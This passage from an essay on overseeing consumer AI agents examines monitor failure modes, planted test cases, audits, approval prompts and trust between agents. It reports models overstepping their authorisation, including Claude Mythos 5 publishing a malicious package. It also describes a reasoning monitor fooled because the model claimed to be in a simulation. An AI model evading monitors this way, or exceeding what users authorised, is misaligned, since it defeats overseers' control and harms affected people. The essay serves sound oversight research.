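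Anthropic took months to find some of the incidents, even though it had central logs, knew what the tests were for and could stop them at any time. The operator of a consumer service has far more traffic to monitor and knows less about what each user wanted. Its live classifiers may catch the harms they target within seconds, but there is little reason to expect it to find other harms faster than Anthropic did in its own tests.

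A consumer service may also no longer have the logs. Anthropic generally keeps the records of its benchmark tests, but if it had a 30-day retention limit like OpenAI's, nobody could have found the January intrusion in August.

### Four ways to miss an incident

The Indian Express reports that METR has identified four ways a monitor that checks each action can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Anthropic has recently experienced something close to each of these failures.

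The instructions didn't mention forms, so they didn't cover the police tip. The first log search didn't include the batch containing the January intrusion. Anthropic found a human error in a different part of its work, where reviewers had dismissed some accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models continued to train in them for longer than they should have.

Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three intrusions. Among its live blocking monitors, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic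 found that the monitor classed the activity as harmless because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. This is good evidence for the earlier advice that innocent-looking reasoning shouldn't lower an action's suspicion score.

Each failure has a different remedy. A better classifier wouldn't have found the January intrusion, because the search never passed that transcript to a classifier. Before retraining its monitor after a missed incident, a company should check whether the monitor received the session at all.

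### Planted test cases

Replaying old incidents tests a monitor only on failures the company has already found, and the developers may have built the monitor with those failures in mind. A company can measure recall better by planting new test cases. Staff write sessions in which an agent does something harmful, run them from test accounts with tools that can't reach real people, and mix them into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers.

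Because staff know how many cases they planted and when each harm began, they can measure both recall and detection delay. Suppose they plant 60 cases and the service finds 48, 27 of them within an hour and the other 21 within a week. Recall is 80%, with a 95% range of about 68–88%. The median delay for the cases it found is under an hour, but it found only 45% of all 60 that quickly and missed 12 entirely. A company should therefore report the share of all planted cases found within an hour, a day and a week, instead of an average that leaves out the misses.

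Measuring detection delays in real incidents has a similar problem. An August 2026 incident that takes seven months to find won't be on a list made that October. The recent incidents on any list are mostly those found quickly, so detection can seem to be improving when it isn't. To compare two periods fairly, a company should allow the same time for discovery in each, for example by counting only incidents found within 60 days. On that measure, the police tip would count as a miss.

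Staff can only plant cases of harms they have thought of, and few would have thought of a false murder tip. Planted sessions may also be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make recall look too high. Staff could reduce this problem by basing some cases on complaints from users and third parties, and by having people outside the monitoring team write others. They also need to remove the planted sessions before estimating prevalence.

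The exercise should continue after the alert. A planted case modelled on Raine or Tumbler Ridge would have tested whether repeated flags reached a person, how long that took and what the person decided. The exercise has to end before anyone calls the police, but reviewers can still record whether they would have called and why. If two trained reviewers often disagree about the same case, the written threshold is probably too vague.

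### Outside audit

Staff who build a monitor may not notice that it leaves out a whole category of sessions. Outside auditors can ask for a list of every system that produces logs and check whether the monitor read the logs from each one. For example, if billing records show 10 million sessions and the monitor scored 9.4 million, the company has to account for the other 600,000 before anyone debates the monitor's recall.

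Anthropic's fourth incident suggests that even preparing for an audit can help, because staff found the missing batch while collecting material for METR. The agreement for METR's investigation gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which an auditor needs in order to look for incidents beyond the known ones. It also allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The investigation was initially to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

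METR had already done a more limited review of Anthropic's work. In early 2026, Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) published its review with an appendix explaining its methods and the differences between the two versions of the review. Auditors can use this kind of review to test a company's arguments against evidence the public can't see. It is less suited to measuring recall, which requires a random sample of sessions like the one described earlier.

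Auditors of a consumer service would also need to examine what happened after each alert. They could take a random sample of suspended accounts and check how many suspensions were mistaken, how long appeals took and whether a different person decided them. A low number of appeals wouldn't prove that the suspensions were right, because some users will open an account with another company instead of appealing.

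## Which oversight methods from contained sites work in the open

A bank can give its auditors a list of its agents, the staff who use them and the tasks they do. Nobody could compile such a list for everyone who runs an agent at home, yet many standard oversight methods depend on one. At a contained site, oversight usually relies on six conditions:

- A perimeter surrounds the systems and data that the agent can reach.
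- The organisation knows who uses the agent.
- Someone has written down the task.
- The logs are complete and in one place.
- Reviewers understand the work well enough to judge it.
- Someone has both the authority and the technical means to stop the agent.

Contained sites don't fully meet these conditions either. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and identified five assumptions of ordinary software testing that agents break. For example, testers assume they can state requirements exactly, but even in a hospital, the meaning of "escalate appropriately" depends on context. They also assume they can establish before release that a system works, but an agent's memory and tools keep changing. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with change over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. These assumptions are even less reliable for a consumer agent,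 because its tasks and surroundings can change within a single session.

The table shows how eight common methods fare outside a contained site.

| Method | Relies mainly on | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | Perimeter, written task | Carries over if changed | Personal tasks keep changing, so access has to be narrow, temporary and easy to withdraw. |
| Sandboxing | Perimeter | Carries over | Software can confine code and files on any machine, though it can't contain an email after the agent sends it. |
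| Approval before risky actions | Trained reviewers, written task | Carries over if changed | Users approve too readily, so prompts should be rare and specific, with fixed limits behind them. |
| Full trace review | Complete logs, trained reviewers | Does not carry over | There are too many sessions, they contain private material, and some traces never reach a company. |
| Network monitoring | Perimeter, known users | Does not carry over | Few homes have anyone watching the network, and a personal agent may have good reason to visit almost any site. |
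| Staged release | Known users, authority to stop | Carries over for hosted agents | A company can give a new version to a few accounts and withdraw it. |
| Emergency stop | Perimeter, authority to stop | Carries over if changed | A company can stop agents it hosts. Other agents need a stop control on the user's device. |
| Post-incident review | Complete logs | Carries over if changed | Several parties hold parts of the record and have to save and share them before they expire. |

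### Access limits, sandboxes and staged release

Least-privilege access means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that sorts mail might be allowed to read and label messages but not send them. If the mail provider enforces this limit, it holds even when a malicious email hijacks the agent. An employer can set such limits once for each job, but a personal agent may get a new job every hour and need new limits each time.

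Current products make it hard to adjust an agent's limits. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder, and an old session kept its access when reopened. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no permission settings for the remote browser. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT needed approval to do so. These details may have changed, but both companies could have offered the missing controls without advances in AI.

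Sandboxing works much the same at home as at work. It can also reduce interruptions, because code that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The reduction would be smaller for a personal agent, which mostly acts outside the sandbox by sending messages, making bookings and paying for things.

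Staged release can work better on a consumer service than in a bank. If a company with 10 million sessions a day gives a new version to 1% of accounts, it gets about 100,000 test sessions a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 99.9% chance of appearing within a week. A pilot with 200 bank employees would probably miss it. But the bank's employees know they are testing the new version and can report problems, while the consumer service has to recognise the fault from its own monitoring or from complaints. Someone outside the trial who receives a strange email from an agent won't know about it.

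### How people use approval prompts

At a contained site, the person who approves an agent's action often has other ways to check its work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A consumer may have only a prompt to allow the next step.

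The largest set of figures on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and its API. Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

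Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible for programmers, who can test code and restore an earlier version. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many harms were prevented. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

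In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked them as involving a person when they didn't. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 of 998,481, appeared irreversible. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those a person had approved.

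The 0.8% figure probably understates the problem for consumer agents. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes, whereas personal agents often make payments and send messages. Even at 0.8%, about 27% of sessions would include at least one irreversible action if each session had 40 actions and the irreversible ones were spread randomly.

Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate doesn't show whether users are careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A better test is how often they approve actions they didn't ask for.

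### A test with 113 consumers

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran such a test with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

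One group had to approve every action. A second group had an AI model that allowed some actions and asked them about the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
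| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

In this test, the model in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions for human review. Nearly half still went ahead because people approved them, so better detection alone wouldn't have helped.

Standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

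Some approvals may have been sensible. In the group that approved every action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The 35% who let it read private messages are harder to explain, but this was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, and people might be more careful with their own inbox. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment. The difference between that group and the one with model review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

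### Approval fatigue and automatic review

An 11-minute session is too short to show what happens after months of prompts. The evidence on fatigue mostly comes from people who already use agents. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample was small and recruited through university department mailing lists and LinkedIn. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

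People may also overestimate how carefully they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people's everyday AI use and found that users often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. An app therefore shouldn't ask for approval less often just because a user has approved many requests in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of growing trust.

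A prompt asking the user to approve an action is also less useful if the agent decides what to mention. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites and email. In one part of the test, a DeepSeek model always received the page containing a decisive fact about the person affected before it had to act. It still confirmed the harmful action in 39–87% of runs, depending on where that fact appeared, and rarely told the user. The software that enforces permissions should therefore generate the prompt and show the recipient, the amount and whether the user can undo the action.

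Automatic review can replace some permission prompts. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence it. Anthropic reports that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses staff examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite earlier work.

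Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than skipping approval but may be worse than checking every action carefully. Many consumers don't check carefully, so automatic review like this would probably help them, but it needs to be visible to them. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling them, including creating an email draft. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its automatic review interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many harmful actions the review misses.

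Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, advises governments not to require human approval of every action. In Yan's test, people who had to approve every action blocked the most unrequested ones, but they still let 40% through, and in ordinary use they would face prompts every day. A better rule would require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo and add fixed limits, such as a daily spending cap, that still apply when the user clicks "yes" without reading.

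### Reviewing traces and stopping agents

If a bank's agents run 500 sessions a day and each takes ten minutes to review, about ten people could read them all. A consumer service with 10 million sessions a day would need more than 200,000 reviewers working at the same speed, so it has to rely on the cascades and tiered logs described earlier.

Network monitoring works at a bank, which can list the sites its document-checking agent needs and block the rest. It fails for a personal agent on a home computer, because the agent shares a connection with the user's browser and any list long enough to cover the user's requests would include sites where the agent could do harm. A company that hosts the agent's browser can still block known malicious addresses and limit how often the agent contacts any one site.

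Stopping one agent requires control over its tools, which Summer Yue didn't have from her phone. Stopping many agents at once is harder. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can halt a fault that spreads through shared services such as tool directories. It is also unclear who would be legally protected if they interrupted everyone else's agents. Until operators agree on a shared stop procedure, each agent needs its own limits on spending, number of actions and use of each tool.

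### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues divide deployments of interacting agents into three tiers according to the rules that bind every agent involved:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where each agent came from | A company's own IT help agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, or a platform they all use | A shared agreement and shared technical systems | A retailer's buying agent and a supplier's sales agent under contract |
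| Open environment | Nobody sets rules for all of them | Proof about the other agent, or no trust at all | An agent that contacts strangers on the web |

The organisation decides which tier its agent enters. A customer-service agent, for example, moves from the second tier to the third if it starts accepting requests from people or agents who haven't agreed to any terms. The available controls differ by tier. Within one organisation, staff can inspect every agent and switch any of them off. Under a shared agreement, they can demand joint tests and settle disputes under the contract. In the open, they can control only their own side of the interaction.

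Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation can't inspect a stranger's agent, and past good behaviour is weak evidence because an attacker can behave well until the stakes are high. Reputation scores don't solve this, since one operator can create many identities that rate one another highly, and an agent that cheats can return under a new name.

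Language models also seem poor at spotting a dishonest partner. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These results come from games and debates rather than purchases, but they are a good reason not to let an agent decide for itself whom to trust.

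An agent can treat a counterparty as hostile and still deal with it. A shop's agent can answer a question from a stranger's agent, as long as it treats the message as information rather than an instruction, reveals nothing private and has no power to grant a large refund. The same caution applies to tools the agent finds online. Most counterparties will be harmless, so these limits will inconvenience many honest users. They are still sensible for large payments, because an attacker who finds one agent that trusts strangers can exploit it repeatedly.

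An organisation that wants its agent to do more in the open can join voluntary schemes that identify agents, for example through signed requests. Payment networks are also creating some common rules. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent made the purchase. This helps them investigate disputed payments, but it doesn't show that the agent understood what its user wanted.

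Reid and colleagues wrote their framework for organisations and left interactions between personal agents to future work. Their advice on strangers applies at least as strongly to a personal agent, because its user has no security team to notice a mistake.

### One email agent in a bank and on a phone

Suppose a mortgage adviser at a bank and a tenant on her phone use the same email agent. Each receives a message from an unfamiliar address asking for copies of someone's passport and payslips. The adviser's sender claims to be a client's solicitor, and the tenant's claims to be a letting agency.

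| Control | In the bank | On the private phone |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | The agent can send documents only to addresses in the client's file. | The agent often has to write to new people. The app can hold documents for unfamiliar addresses. |
| Sandboxing | The agent opens attachments on an isolated machine. | The phone or the app maker's server can do the same. |
| Approval | The adviser knows the case and can call the solicitor. | The tenant may be busy and not know the agency's real address. |
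| Full trace review | Compliance staff can read every session on the case. | Automated checks read the session if a company hosts the agent or its model. |
| Network monitoring | The bank's mail system blocks payslips going to an unknown address. | The mail provider has no reason to stop her sending her own payslips. |
| Staged release | Ten advisers try the agent for a month and report problems. | The maker tries it on 1% of accounts and watches for signs of harm. |
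| Emergency stop | The IT department disables the agent for all staff. | She can withdraw its access to her mail. The maker can stop a hosted version. |
| Post-incident review | The bank has the trace and knows the adviser and the client. | The app maker, the mail provider and the recipient each have part of the record. |

If both requests are fraudulent, the bank's agent can't send the documents, whether or not the adviser notices anything, because the address isn't in the client's file. A similar block on the phone would also stop many genuine requests, so the result there depends on how the tenant answers a prompt.

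The app could improve her chances by telling her that she has never written to this address and by waiting ten minutes before sending the documents, so that she could cancel a mistaken approval. The delay would do little harm if the agency were genuine, but it wouldn't help if she still believed the message.

Suppose a tenant's agent contacts her bank about a mortgage. If the agent connects through her bank account under terms she has accepted, the bank can treat the exchange as federated. If it sends an ordinary email from an unfamiliar address, the bank's agent should treat it as unknown, even though the tenant is a real customer.

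### Whether constraints could replace monitoring

Despite these difficulties, Srikumar and Nguyen argue for monitoring agents as well as restricting what they can do. They write that sandboxes and limits on an agent's abilities are enough on their own only if someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted.

Constraints on an agent's actions can prevent harm even when nobody predicted the cause. An agent that can't send email can't leak a passport by email, even if it falls for a prompt injection, misunderstands its instructions or has a fault nobody imagined. Designers need to predict which actions could be dangerous, but not why an agent would take them. Constraints also work when the agent runs on a downloaded model and no company has a log to monitor.

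Access restrictions work less well when the harmful action is one the agent needs for its job. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym place used an ordinary cancellation function. Removing that function would have prevented the harm but also stopped users from cancelling their own bookings.

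Monitoring also depends on prediction, because people must choose in advance which signs a live monitor looks for. An unexpected harm, such as the false police tip, may not match any of them. The main advantage of monitoring is that people can search stored traces again after they learn what to look for. They can then add a constraint based on what they find, such as requiring a login check before any cancellation.

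A company should start with constraints on actions that are hard to undo, and use monitoring to find harm in the actions it still permits. It should also test the constraints, because some depend on an AI model's judgement. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories to apply a user's "never" rule. In a simulation, the software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A fixed spending cap avoids this kind of error because enforcing it only requires comparing two numbers.
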